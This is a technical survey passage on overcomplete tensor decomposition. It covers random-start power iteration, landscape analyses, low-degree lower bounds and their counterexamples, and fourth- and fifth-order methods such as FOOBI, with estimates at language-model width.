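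Suppose $x$ has correlation $t=\langle a_1,x\rangle$ with the first component and is otherwise unrelated to the components. The first term of the sum is $t^2a_1$. The other terms, each about $1/d$ long, add up to a vector of length about $\sqrt r/d$, the same interference that limits the accuracy of Ding and colleagues' estimates. While $t^2$ is smaller than this, normalizing gives

$$t_{\text{new}}\approx t^2\,\frac{d}{\sqrt r}.$$

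The correlation therefore grows only if $t$ is above about $\sqrt r/d$. Above that threshold it grows quickly, because the ratio of $t$ to the threshold squares at every step. Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2014), in *Analyzing Tensor Power Method Dynamics in Overcomplete Regime*, use this argument to motivate the first step of their proof. The argument is only a heuristic, because after one step $x$ depends on the components and the other terms no longer have independent random directions.

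With 262,144 components in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is $512/4096=0.125$. If we include $t^2a_1$ in the length, a start with correlation 0.25 would rise to about 0.45, 0.85 and 0.98 in three steps. But a random start typically has a correlation of only 0.016 with a given component. Even its largest correlation with any component is only about $\sqrt{2\ln r/d}\approx0.08$, which falls to 0.05 after one step and to near the background level after the next.

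| $r$ at $d=4096$ | Threshold, about $\sqrt r/d$ | Best correlation of a random start |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 65,536 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 131,072 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 262,144 | 0.125 | 0.08 |

By this estimate, random starts stop working at about 94,000 components. However, the average of $\langle a_i,x\rangle^4$ is $3/d^2$ rather than $1/d^2$, and correcting this multiplies the threshold by $\sqrt3$ and lowers the limit to about 28,000. Either way, the limit grows like $d\log d$, far below $d^{3/2}$ when $d$ is large.

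Restarting does not solve the problem, because the chance of passing the threshold falls exponentially in $r/d$. For 262,144 components, the threshold, including the factor $\sqrt3$, is about 0.22, or 14 standard deviations. Passing it once would take more than $10^{37}$ random starts.

### Guarantees from a good start

In *Analyzing Tensor Power Method Dynamics*, Anandkumar and colleagues proved that the iteration works when the starting correlation is a little above the heuristic threshold. They assume random components, a rank that grows more slowly than $d^{3/2}$, and a starting correlation of at least $d^\beta\sqrt r/d$ for some constant $\beta>0$. The correlation then gets close to 1 within about $\log\log d$ steps.

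Their *Guaranteed Non-Orthogonal Tensor Decomposition* covers the same ranks but requires the iteration to start within a constant distance of the component. The limit $d^{3/2}$ comes from the proof's bound on the size of the tensor, which uses sums of $|\langle a_i,x\rangle|^3$. For a typical $x$, such a sum is about $r/d^{3/2}$. Taking absolute values ignores cancellation between positive and negative terms, so the limit may come from the proof rather than the iteration.

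This theorem also requires the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest to be at most a constant times the smaller of $\sqrt d$ and $d^{3/2}/r$. At $d=4096$, the smaller term is 64 for 4,096 components but only 2 for 131,072, so the theorem does not cover features with very different frequencies.

Neither paper shows that a random start is enough. To get a global guarantee, Anandkumar and colleagues start from the top singular vectors of random combinations of the tensor's slices, and they require $r$ to be at most a constant multiple of $d$. The number of starts in their bound is $r$ raised to a constant times $(r/d)^2$. This is polynomial in $r$ when $r/d$ is fixed, but at 64 components per dimension the exponent is 4,096 times that constant.

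Data samples can also serve as starting points. In the mixture models that Anandkumar and colleagues consider, each sample is one component plus independent noise, so it is correlated with that component. An activation vector with $m$ equally strong active features has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt m$ with each. This exceeds $\sqrt r/d$ when $m<d^2/r$, which means fewer than 64 active features at $r=262{,}144$. But the theorem does not cover this case, because the noise here consists of the other active features, whose directions are also in the tensor.

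Random starts seemed to work better in experiments than in theory. Anandkumar and colleagues ran 2,000 starts on tensors with $d=1000$ and up to 2,000 components. At 2,000 components, the successful runs took about 11 steps on average and had a mean squared error of 0.002, which equals $r/d^2$, the squared length of the interference in the heuristic. However, the heuristic also predicts success at this rank, because the best random correlation is about 0.12 and the threshold is only about 0.045. The ranks tested were far below $d^{3/2}$, which is about 31,600 for $d=1000$.

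### The landscape of fourth-order tensors

The theory of random starts is further advanced for fourth-order tensors, where efficient algorithms reach ranks near $d^2$. Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, studied the function

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^r\langle a_i,x\rangle^4$$

on the unit sphere, for components with independent standard Gaussian entries. These components have length about $\sqrt d$. At a random $x$ the function averages $3r$, while in the direction of a component that component's own term is about $d^2$. For $d=4096$ and $r=1{,}048{,}576$, these values are 3.1 million and 16.8 million.

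Their theorem applies when $d^{1+\varepsilon}<r<d^{2-\varepsilon}$ for a fixed $\varepsilon>0$ and $d$ is large enough. It describes the region where $f(x)\ge3(1+\zeta)r$, for any small fixed $\zeta>0$. With high probability, this region contains exactly $2r$ local maxima, one near each component and one near its negative. Up to logarithmic factors, each lies within $\sqrt{r/d^3}$ of the true direction, which is about 0.004 in the example. Gradient ascent with a little randomness therefore finds a component in polynomial time from any start in the region.

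The proof counts local maxima with the Kac–Rice formula, which gives their expected number in a region as an integral that combines the probability density of a zero gradient at each point with the curvature there. Ge and Ma showed that the expected number is at most about $2^{-d/2}$ in the part of the region away from all components. Since the actual number is an integer, it is almost certainly zero. Near each component, they showed by direct calculation that there is exactly one maximum. The region still contains exponentially many saddle points, for example near the midpoint of two components, but ascent can escape them.

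A typical random start lies just outside the region. A stronger version of the theorem lowers the requirement to $f(x)\ge3r+\gamma\sqrt{rd}$, where $\gamma$ is an unspecified constant. At a random point, $f$ typically differs from $3r$ by about $\sqrt{96r}$. At $d=4096$, $\sqrt{rd}$ is 6.5 times as large as this, and the ratio grows like $\sqrt d$, so restarting again doesn't help in high dimension.

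Ge and Ma conjectured that a constant number of optimally sized gradient steps would move a random starting point into the region, because the first step already gains an amount proportional to $\sqrt{rd}$. They left open whether false maxima exist outside that region. They also expected their techniques to extend to third-order tensors, but did not prove this.

### Random starts take many steps

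Several papers had suggested that power iteration needs only about $\log d$ steps from a random start. Wu and Zhou (2022), in *Lower Bounds for the Convergence of Tensor Power Iteration*, showed that this is false for random fourth-order tensors whose rank is much larger than $d^{3/2}$ and much smaller than $d^2$. With high probability, the correlation with every component stays below any fixed positive constant for all step counts much smaller than

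$$\frac{r^{2/3}}{d\,(\log r)^{1/3}} .$$

A short calculation suggests why the iteration is slow. For a fourth-order tensor, the update is the normalized sum $\sum_i\langle a_i,x\rangle^3a_i$. In Ge and Ma's scaling, this sum has a part of length about $3r$ along $x$ and a perpendicular part of length about $\sqrt{15rd}$. One step therefore turns $x$ by only about $1.3\sqrt{d/r}$ radians. With 1,048,576 components in 4,096 dimensions, this angle is less than five degrees.

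The slope of $f$ in the perpendicular direction is about $4\sqrt{15rd}$. Multiplying the slope by the angle gives a gain of $20d$ per step. Wu and Zhou proved that, for any fixed $t$, $f$ equals $3r+20td$ after $t$ steps, plus an error much smaller than $d$. At this rate, gaining $\sqrt{rd}$ takes about $\sqrt{r/d}/20$ steps, which grows as a power of $d$. This does not refute the conjecture about gradient steps of the best size, since those can turn $x$ much further.

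These asymptotic results are weak at the width of a language model. With 1,048,576 components and $d=4096$, the lower bound is about one step, and the gain from a single step, 81,920, exceeds $\sqrt{rd}=65{,}536$.

Wu and Zhou ran 1,000 random starts of 1,000 steps each for every pair of $r$ and $d$. Most runs found a component when $r$ was well below $d^2$, and the success rate dropped sharply near $d^2$. In a second experiment with $r=d^{1.8}$, the number of steps needed grew as a power of $d$. They believe polynomially many steps are enough whenever $r$ is well below $d^2$, but this remains unproved. If they are right, simple iteration reaches the same rank as the best known algorithms for fourth-order tensors, but more slowly than people had thought.

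The lower bound extends to all even orders but not to order three. At order three, $\langle a,x\rangle^2a$ averages to zero over $a$ and $-a$, so no average term keeps the iterate near its start. Wu and Zhou left odd orders open. For third-order tensors, the argument that random starts fail at ranks near $d^{3/2}$ is still only heuristic.

### Why a bad landscape does not prove hardness

Even if random starts do fail at order three, other methods may succeed on the same tensor. Take two unit vectors in the plane, at angles of $30°$ and $-30°$. At a unit vector with angle $\theta$, their cubic polynomial is

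$$\cos^3(\theta-30°)+\cos^3(\theta+30°)=\tfrac{3\sqrt3}{4}\cos\theta .$$

The only peak is at $\theta=0$, halfway between the components, and neither component is even a local maximum. Gradient ascent therefore leads to the wrong answer from almost every start. But simultaneous diagonalization recovers both components immediately. The quotient of the two slices is

$$T_2T_1^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1/3&0\end{pmatrix},$$

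and its eigenvectors $(1,\pm1/\sqrt3)$ point along the components. A linear change of coordinates that makes the components perpendicular would also repair the landscape, giving each component its own peak.

A better objective can help with overcomplete tensors too. *Landscape analysis of an improved power method for tensor decomposition* (2021) projects a power of $x$, such as $x\otimes x$, onto the span of the same powers of the components, and maximizes the squared length of that projection instead of the polynomial. For an exact tensor, the only local maxima above a certain value are the components and their negatives, and a random start falls below that value by only a logarithmic factor. The span can be computed from a flattening of a fourth-order tensor, but not from the flattenings of a third-order tensor when $r>d$, because their rank is at most $d$.

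In tensor PCA, the problem of finding one hidden vector in a noisy tensor, simple power iteration needs a much stronger signal than sum-of-squares and spectral methods. For a third-order tensor with noise of variance one in each entry, power iteration from a random start needs a signal strength of roughly $d$. *Sharp Analysis of Power Iteration for Tensor PCA* (2024) notes that earlier work had not settled how power iteration behaves at that scale. Hopkins, Shi and Steurer showed in 2015 that sum-of-squares and spectral methods need only about $d^{3/4}$, which at $d=4096$ is 512 instead of 4,096.

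Local search can sometimes close such a gap. When the hidden vector is sparse enough, *Almost-Optimal Local-Search Methods for Sparse Tensor PCA* (2025) gives an objective whose only local maximum in the set searched is the hidden vector. This holds at signal strengths within a logarithmic factor of those the best known algorithms need.

Neural network training is a similar example. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026), a two-layer network learns by gradient flow to imitate a fixed network. When both have the same width, training can stop in poor local minima, which sit at several distinct loss levels. When the fixed network has 17 neurons and the learner has 19, these minima become much rarer and the final loss concentrates near zero, even though the function to be learned is the same.

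Although proving that a function's landscape is good gives an algorithm, proving that it is bad rules out only methods that climb that function. Kothari and colleagues therefore argue for a limit at $d^{3/2}$ using lower bounds for low-degree polynomials, which apply to a much broader class of algorithms.

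## How strong is the evidence that the limit is real?

Wein's lower bound is the main evidence that efficient algorithms cannot get past $d^{3/2}$. It concerns a tensor in which one component has slightly more weight than the rest,

$$T=(1+\delta)\,a_1^{\otimes3}+\sum_{j=2}^{r}a_j^{\otimes3},$$

where every entry of every component is an independent random sign, $+1$ or $-1$. If $r$ exceeds $d^{3/2}$ by a fixed power of $d$, then polynomials in the entries of $T$ estimate $a_1$ no better than a constant guess, unless their degree is itself at least some small power of $d$. Below $d^{3/2}$, polynomials of degree about $\log d$ succeed.

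This does not prove that the problem is hard, because polynomials are only one class of algorithms. The class is broad and includes, for example, spectral methods, which repeatedly multiply a vector by a matrix and need only about $\log d$ multiplications when the top eigenvalue stands out clearly. But it is not always clear whether an algorithm belongs to the class. Wein notes that the algorithm of Ding and colleagues has several stages and seems difficult to write as a single polynomial, although it stops working at the same rank. Nobody expects an unconditional proof for all algorithms soon, since it would also show that P ≠ NP.

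The theorem is also asymptotic. With its explicit constants, at $d=4096$ it rules out even degree-one polynomials only when there are more than 134 million components, and a tensor of that width determines fewer than 3 million components.

### Reading a component from the fractional parts

Without noise, a trivial algorithm that Wein credits to Bruce Hajek solves Wein's problem at any rank. With $\delta=0.1$, the first component contributes $1.1$ times its own $l$-th entry to the entry of $T$ in position $(1,1,l)$, because the other two factors are both its first entry, which is $\pm1$, and multiply to 1. The other components together contribute an integer. If that integer is 37, the entry of $T$ is 38.1 when the $l$-th entry of $a_1$ is $+1$ and 35.9 when it is $-1$. The fractional part is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so reading 4,096 of the tensor's 69 billion entries gives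 all of $a_1$.

Low-degree polynomials cannot approximate this, because the fractional part jumps at every integer. The theorem is therefore correct, but it is not evidence of hardness for exact tensors. Wein presents it as evidence only when the tensor contains noise.

Very little noise is needed to meet Wein's condition, which is Gaussian noise with variance well above 1 in each entry. A standard deviation of 2 makes the fractional parts uniform to within about one part in $10^{34}$. With 1,048,576 components, a typical entry of $T$ is about $\sqrt r=1{,}024$, so this noise changes it by about 0.2%.

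Wein believes the low-degree method for ranks below $d^{3/2}$ tolerates noise with any standard deviation well below $d^{3/4}$, which is 512 at $d=4096$. When $r=d^{3/2}$, a typical entry of the tensor is also about $d^{3/4}$. The noisy version of the problem is the relevant one for recovering features, because moments estimated from samples contain sampling error.

### The equal-weight case

The extra weight on $a_1$ distinguishes it as the component to estimate. If all the weights were equal, relabelling the components would leave the tensor unchanged, so nothing in the tensor would identify which component was $a_1$. Failure to estimate $a_1$ would then not be evidence for the limit.

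Wein's result extends to full decomposition when the weights are unequal. An algorithm that finds all the components and weights, for any weights between 1 and $1+\delta$, also finds the heaviest component. So if finding the heaviest component is hard, decomposing such tensors is hard too. Features in a real network also have unequal weights. But there is no lower bound for the standard equal-weight model.

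Wein suggests instead studying the problem of testing whether a random tensor has rank $r$ or $r+1$. An efficient decomposition algorithm would provide an efficient test, since one could count the components it returns. So if no efficient test exists, no efficient decomposition algorithm exists either.

A short calculation with one simple statistic points to the same threshold. The sum of the squared entries of an equal-weight tensor is

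$$\|T\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^3=r\,d^3+\sum_{i\ne j}\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^3 .$$

One more component adds about $d^3$ to the statistic. The last sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of about $5.5\,r\,d^{3/2}$, so the statistic can detect the extra component only when $r$ is well below $d^{3/2}$. At $d=4096$, the added amount is about 2.9 standard deviations for 16,384 components, but only 0.05 for 1,048,576. Other polynomials might detect the extra component at larger $r$, and a lower bound would have to rule them all out.

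The test can also become trivial in exact arithmetic. If the components have entries $\pm 1$, each entry of $T$ is a sum of $r$ odd numbers and so has the same parity as $r$. A single entry then distinguishes rank $r$ from rank $r+1$. To be meaningful, the test needs noise or components with continuous entries.

Wein also proposes a second route, which keeps the weights equal and gives the algorithm a small hint about one component.

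Since 2023, progress on tests of this kind has come mainly from work on random graphs. In these tests, both alternatives have hidden structure, whereas most low-degree lower bounds compare structured data with pure noise, whose independent entries make the calculation manageable. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (Carpentier, Giancola and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier works that handle such cases, for example by testing between graphs with different numbers of hidden communities. It constructs polynomials that are almost uncorrelated with one another under one of the structured models, which makes the bound easier to compute. The paper applies this method to graphs with a hidden dense group, hidden communities or a hidden ordering, provided the structure is weak.

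The number of communities in a graph is closely analogous to the rank of a tensor, but the method used for communities does not apply directly to tensors because a random tensor of rank $r$ is not a weak signal added to independent noise. No bound for testing rank $r$ against $r+1$ appears to have been published.

### Where exact methods beat the predictions

The fractional-part algorithm belongs to a family of methods that succeed where low-degree polynomials fail. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys the main examples.

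One is a system of $m$ equations in $n$ unknown bits, where each equation gives the parity of the sum of three of the bits. The task is to decide whether the equations have a common solution or have random right-hand sides. Gaussian elimination solves it once $m$ is well above $n$, but low-degree polynomials fail when $m$ is well below $n^{3/2}$.

Another example is the problem of finding a vector of signs hidden in a random subspace of $\mathbb{R}^n$. Low-degree polynomials find it only if the subspace's dimension is well below $\sqrt n$, but lattice basis reduction, which searches for short integer combinations of vectors, succeeds up to dimension $n-1$. For $n=4096$, these limits are about 64 and 4,095.

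Both methods depend on exact relations. If a small fixed fraction of the parity equations are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails, and researchers believe the problem is hard below $n^{3/2}$. For such problems the low-degree threshold may still describe what is possible with realistic data, which is why Wein does not treat these examples as serious failures.

Exact tensor decomposition remains a more open problem than the noisy version. The known algebraic algorithms for generic components work only at ranks below $2d$, but low-degree bounds are weak evidence that no better algebraic method exists.

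### The low-degree conjecture and its refutation

Samuel Hopkins tried to state precisely when low-degree failure implies hardness, in his 2018 doctoral thesis. His conjecture concerns tests between a planted distribution $P$, which contains hidden structure, and a null distribution $Q$ without it. The quantity it uses is the low-degree advantage,

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}(P,Q)=\max_{\deg f\le D}\frac{\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q f}},$$

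which measures how far apart a polynomial of degree at most $D$ can pull the two averages, relative to its fluctuations under $Q$.

For graphs, the null distribution includes each possible edge independently with probability one half, and the planted distribution must not change when we relabel the $n$ vertices. If the advantage stays bounded up to degree $(\log n)^{1+c}$ for some fixed $c>0$, the conjecture predicts that no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish the two after we replace a fixed fraction of the planted graph's edges with random ones. The noise rules out methods like Gaussian elimination, and the symmetry rules out tests that look for a few special vertices. In a stronger version of the conjecture, if the advantage stays bounded up to degree $D$, any reliable test needs time of about $n^D$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

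Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues refuted the stronger version in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025). For every noise rate $\varepsilon>0$, they constructed a planted distribution whose advantage is exactly zero up to degree $n^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$. The conjecture therefore predicts almost exponential running time, but their test runs in $n^{O(\log n)}$ time.

The graphs hide the values of a random polynomial over a finite field. Any small set of edges looks completely random, but a technique from error-correcting codes can recover the polynomial even when most of the values are wrong. Relabelling the vertices hides which ones hold the data, and the running time comes from searching for about $\log n$ of them.

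This result did not settle the polynomial-time version, because $n^{O(\log n)}$ grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, although Wein's survey describes Hopkins's conjecture as refuted. Mao (2026) also disproved the polynomial-time version, in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*.

In Mao's construction, each vertex has a hidden vector of bits, computed by evaluating fixed low-degree polynomials at a hidden point. A random bilinear function of two vertices' vectors determines whether an edge joins them. Any small group of these vectors is linearly independent, so the edges in any small set are independent fair coin flips, and the advantage is zero.

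The test picks about $\log n$ vertices as anchors and about $\sqrt n$ others. For each of the others, it records the edges to the anchors as a list of bits, extends the list with products of several of these bits, and checks whether the extended lists are linearly dependent modulo 2. They are almost always independent in a random graph, but in the planted graph they lie in a space of small dimension, which forces a dependence. When the noise rate is small enough, many vertices keep all their anchor edges unchanged. The lists for these vertices are dependent by themselves, so the full set is dependent regardless of the noise in the other lists.

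| Result | Null distribution | Degree up to which polynomials fail | Running time of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhai and colleagues, graphs | independent fair bits | $n^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$ | $n^{O(\log n)}$ |
| Buhai and colleagues, real matrices | dependent entries | about $n^{1/3}$ | polynomial |
| Mao, graphs | independent fair bits | a constant times $(\log n)^{s}$, for any fixed integer $s\ge2$ | $O(n^2)$ |

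Mao's paper is a preprint. Mao used ChatGPT models for help with the proofs and reports checking each proof independently. The construction extends to symmetric tensors of any fixed order and to Gaussian data.

These results weaken the usual defence of low-degree predictions. Researchers could dismiss the earlier exceptions because a little noise eliminated them, but the new tests still work when a constant fraction of the data is corrupted. In the matrix example, the test is the largest eigenvalue, a standard statistic that researchers had expected low-degree polynomials to capture.

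The counterexamples to Hopkins's conjecture do not contradict Wein's lower bound, because the conjecture is about detecting structure and Wein's theorem is about recovering it. Nobody has stated a precise low-degree conjecture for recovery. The graph constructions also contain a carefully designed error-correcting code, and components made of independent random signs have no obvious structure of that kind. Buhai and colleagues also cite a concurrent proof that the conjecture holds when no reordering of the individual bits changes the data's distribution.

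Recovery also has at least one exception. In the broadcasting problem, a label passes down a tree with random errors at each step, and the task is to infer the root's label from the labels at the leaves. Belief propagation, an efficient method, is optimal, but low-degree polynomials fail unless the errors are rare enough. The error rate at which they start to fail is still the limit for certain noise-tolerant versions of the task.

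Without a general conjecture, the case for $d^{3/2}$ rests on similar problems where low-degree predictions have held up. Wein's survey lists dozens of these problems, including hidden cliques, community detection and tensor PCA. The limit is therefore a well-supported prediction for noisy random tensors, but a new algebraic idea could overturn it.

### What other hardness frameworks could add

The evidence would be stronger if independent methods agreed. Many statistical problems have several kinds of lower bound, but tensor decomposition had essentially none before Wein's theorem.

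The main obstacle to proving the limit is that the structure is easy to detect. Most lower bounds for recovery first show that an algorithm cannot distinguish the structured data from noise. But a degree-four polynomial can distinguish a random rank-$r$ tensor from a Gaussian tensor with the same means and covariances whenever $r$ is well below $d^3$, which includes ranks far above those where decomposition starts to seem hard.

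A reduction from planted clique would be the strongest addition to the evidence. The planted clique problem is to find a fully connected group of vertices hidden in a random graph. Known polynomial-time algorithms succeed only if the group has at least about $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ vertices, although a slow search can find groups of size about $2\log_2 n$. A reduction would show that any fast algorithm for tensor decomposition, whatever its method, gives a fast algorithm for finding smaller cliques, which researchers have sought for decades. However, existing reductions usually need detecting the hidden structure to be hard, as well as recovering it, and they produce problems structured differently from a sum of many similar components.

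Lower bounds for the sum-of-squares method would test the approach behind the first algorithms to reach $d^{3/2}$. But these bounds typically show that the method cannot certify a statement, such as an upper bound on the cubic polynomial $T(x,x,x)$, and certification can be harder than recovery. Wein's survey gives an example with random graphs in which every vertex has the same number of neighbours. When a colouring with $k$ colours is hidden in the graph, for a large constant $k$, partial recovery becomes easy once each vertex has more than $k^2$ neighbours, but certifying that a random graph has no such colouring becomes easy only above $4k^2$. A sum-of-squares lower bound for tensors would therefore rule out one type of algorithm without showing that recovery is hard.

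Statistical-query bounds apply to algorithms that have no access to individual samples and receive only averages over the data, each with a small error. Such algorithms may do unlimited computation between queries, so these bounds would exclude methods that polynomials do not obviously cover. However, the bounds require independent samples, and Wein's problem provides a single tensor. One could try to formulate a bound for the original problem of learning features from activation samples, but it would be a different theorem. The framework has also overestimated the difficulty of tensor PCA, predicting a higher threshold than actual algorithms need.

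### What would overturn the conjecture

The clearest refutation would be a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the heaviest component of a slightly noisy random tensor at rank $d^{3/2+\varepsilon}$, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$ and all large $d$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this would mean about 602,000 components at $d=4096$. Success at that one width would be useful in practice, but it would not refute the limit, which concerns how the achievable rank grows with $d$. Removing logarithmic factors from the existing guarantees would not refute it either.

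Under the usual translation from polynomial degree to running time, Wein's bound suggests that any method above the threshold needs time exponential in some power of $d$. A quasi-polynomial algorithm would contradict that prediction but would be consistent with the polynomial-time limit.

An algorithm that works only on exact tensors would show that the computational gap is smaller than it appears, but the conjecture could still hold for noisy tensors, much as the parity problem still seems hard with noise. An algorithm that needs exactly equal weights would also be compatible with Wein's theorem. No algorithm of any of these kinds is known. Wein's 2025 survey still lists tensor decomposition among the problems for which the best known algorithms match the low-degree prediction.

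## What do higher-order moments gain, and what do they cost?

The limit near $d^{3/2}$ applies to third-order tensors, and higher moments raise it. According to Wein, a tensor of order $k$ with $r$ random components has a unique decomposition for $r$ up to a constant times $d^{k-1}$, but efficient algorithms are expected to work only up to about $r = d^{k/2}$. At order four that limit is $d^2$, which is 64 times the third-order limit when $d=4096$. But the fourth-order tensor has about a thousand times as many distinct entries as the third-order one.

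| Order | Limit from counting unknowns | Expected efficient limit, $d^{k/2}$ | Rank that proved algorithms reach | Distinct entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 million | 262,144 | about 262,144, random components only | $1.15\times10^{10}$ |
| 4 | 2.9 billion | 16.8 million | 2.8 million | $1.17\times10^{13}$ |
| 5 | $2.4\times10^{12}$ | 1.1 billion | 8.4 million | $9.6\times10^{15}$ |
| 6 | $1.6\times10^{15}$ | 69 billion | 8.4 million | $6.6\times10^{18}$ |

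These figures are for $d=4096$ and omit logarithmic factors. The expected limits also omit constants. At orders four to six, the algorithms with proven guarantees work for generic components.

The fifth-order algorithm is the simplest. Janzamin, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors*, explain that we can regroup the five indices of $\sum_i a_i^{\otimes5}$ to get a $d^2\times d^2\times d$ tensor,

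$$\sum_i b_i\otimes b_i\otimes a_i,\qquad b_i=a_i\otimes a_i .$$

Simultaneous diagonalization needs the $b_i$ to be linearly independent and no two $a_i$ to be parallel. For components in general position, this allows $r$ up to $d(d+1)/2$, which is 8,390,656 for $d = 4096$. The same regrouping at order $2m+1$ reaches ranks proportional to $d^m$. Going from fifth to sixth order does not raise the rank limit, because the method still needs an index left over. In 2023, Wein knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that did better at order five or above.

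### Why a fourth-order tensor is easier than a third-order one

At order three, even Koszul–Young flattenings cannot show a rank above $2d$. A fourth-order tensor has a much simpler flattening that can, because its indices split evenly into two pairs and give a $d^2\times d^2$ matrix:

$$M=\sum_{i=1}^r\kappa_i\,b_ib_i^\top .$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is the weight of component $i$. If the $b_i$ are linearly independent, $M$ has rank $r$ and its column space contains every $b_i$.

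Janzamin and colleagues note that it is easy to write down a fourth-order tensor of rank at least $d^2$, because the rank of its flattening is a lower bound on its own rank. Nobody has constructed an explicit family of third-order tensors whose rank grows faster than linearly in $d$, although almost all such tensors have rank of order $d^2$. Such a construction would settle decades-old open questions about circuit size.

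### The FOOBI algorithm

In 2007, Lieven De Lathauwer and colleagues published FOOBI (Fourth-Order-Only Blind Identification), a method for fourth-order tensors. It starts with the eigendecomposition of the flattening, $M=UDU^\top$. If the weights are positive, $UD^{1/2}$ has the same column space as the matrix with columns $\sqrt{\kappa_i}\,b_i$, but the two can differ by any rotation in $r$ dimensions. The same rotation problem made the covariance matrix insufficient.

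The fourth-order tensor resolves this ambiguity because each $b_i$, rearranged as a $d\times d$ matrix, is $a_ia_i^\top$, which has rank one, while most combinations of the columns have higher rank. FOOBI therefore looks for the vectors $x$ for which $UD^{1/2}x$, rearranged the same way, has rank one. It sets every $2\times2$ determinant of this matrix to zero and treats each product $x_jx_k$ as a separate unknown, which makes the equations linear. The last step of the Koszul–Young algorithm uses the same kind of equations.

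We can try this on the five components in four dimensions from earlier, the coordinate vectors and $(1,1,1,1)$. A combination of the five matrices $a_ia_i^\top$ has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}c_1+t&t&t&t\\t&c_2+t&t&t\\t&t&c_3+t&t\\t&t&t&c_4+t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant from rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 3 is $(c_1+t)t-t^2=c_1t$, so $c_1t=0$, and similarly for the other $c_i$. The determinant from rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 2 then gives $c_1c_2=0$, and likewise for every other pair. Of the 15 products of the five unknowns, only the five squares can be nonzero. Every rank-one matrix in the space therefore has exactly one nonzero coefficient, so it is a multiple of one of the five original matrices.

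In practice FOOBI has only a rotated basis, so the components are not directly available. Simultaneous diagonalization separates the $r$ solutions $x_i$, as in the Koszul–Young algorithm. Each $x_i$ gives one $b_i$ up to scale. When $b_i$ is rearranged as a matrix, its top eigenvector gives the direction $a_i$ up to sign. No fourth-order method can determine the sign, because $a_i^{\otimes4}$ is the same for $a_i$ and $-a_i$.

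A count of equations suggests how far this can go. There are about $d^4/8$ different determinants. For any four different indices, one of three determinants follows from the other two, which leaves about $d^4/12$ independent equations. The $r$ entries of $x$ have about $r^2/2$ products, so the equations can determine them only if

$$r\lesssim\frac{d^2}{\sqrt6}\approx0.41\,d^2,$$

or 6.8 million at $d=4096$. The proved range is about $d^2/6$, or 2.8 million.

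Kothari and colleagues note that the original analysis of this approach contained an error, which Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan corrected. The version above assumes positive weights, but Janzamin and colleagues note that this assumption is unnecessary. That matters for features that are active very often, because their fourth cumulant can be negative.

FOOBI can also tolerate noise. Ma and colleagues proved that a sum-of-squares version recovers every component with a relative error of at most a constant times

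$$\frac{\|E\|}{\sigma_{\min}}\cdot\kappa(a_1,\dots,a_r).$$

Here $\|E\|$ is the norm of the tensor's error, flattened to a $d^2\times d^2$ matrix, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the exact tensor's flattening. The last factor is a condition number that depends on how close the components are to violating the method's independence conditions. For smoothed components with $r\le d^2/10$, or 1.7 million at $d=4096$, this condition number is at most polynomial in $d$ with high probability.

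### Computing the missing fifth-order entries

A fifth-order tensor would allow plain simultaneous diagonalization, but it has about 820 times as many distinct entries as a fourth-order one. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension* (Shi, Lindberg and Kileel, 2025) calculates the extra entries instead of measuring them. It builds on an algorithm by Brachat, Comon, Mourrain and Tsigaridas.

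We first rescale each component $a_i$ so that its first entry is 1 and put the scale into a weight $w_i$. The fourth-order tensor $\sum_iw_ia_i^{\otimes4}$ is then a slice of the fifth-order tensor $\sum_iw_ia_i^{\otimes5}$, because fixing one index at 1 multiplies each term by the first entry of $a_i$, which is 1. The method treats the other fifth-order entries as unknowns. As in Koiran's algorithm for third-order tensors, the equations for these unknowns come from requiring the matrices used in simultaneous diagonalization to commute.

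Some of these equations are linear and others are quadratic. If the linear ones determine all the unknowns, linear algebra alone is enough to find the decomposition and prove that it is unique. Shi and colleagues proved that this happens for generic fourth-order tensors of rank up to $2d-1$ when $d\ge4$. At $d=4096$ that is 8,191 components, far fewer than FOOBI can handle.

They conjecture that the method works at much higher ranks. If a particular set of linear equations has full rank whenever it contains at least as many equations as unknowns, the limit rises to about $0.432\,d^2$, or 7.2 million components at $d=4096$. This is about 6% above the limit estimated for FOOBI by counting. For dimensions 3 to 18, Shi and colleagues verified similar ranks by computer, up to 143 components in 18 dimensions. They calculated the rank of the equations exactly for specific components, since one successful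 choice proves the result for almost all others.

The method assumes exact arithmetic and an exact tensor. At the width of a language model, it would involve 11 billion unknown entries with 8,191 components and about $9\times10^{15}$ near the conjectured limit. For higher even orders $k$, Shi and colleagues expect ranks proportional to $d^{k/2}$ but have no proof. This would raise the sixth-order limit in the table from order $d^2$ to order $d^3$.

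### Storage, and when the tensor is unnecessary

At four bytes per entry, the distinct entries of a third-order tensor at $d=4096$ take up 46 gigabytes, and those of a fourth-order tensor 47 terabytes. A large computing cluster can store either. A fifth-order tensor would need 39 petabytes.

FOOBI needs much more memory than the tensor itself takes up. According to *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019), it needs additional memory of order $d^4r^2+r^4$ and at least $r^6$ operations. With a million components, just storing a basis for the column space of $M$ takes about as much memory as the tensor, since each basis vector has $d^2$ entries.

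Power iteration can run directly on samples, as it can at order three. For the fourth cumulant, one step from a unit vector $u$ computes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle y,u\rangle^3\,y\big]-3\,(u^\top Cu)\,Cu ,$$

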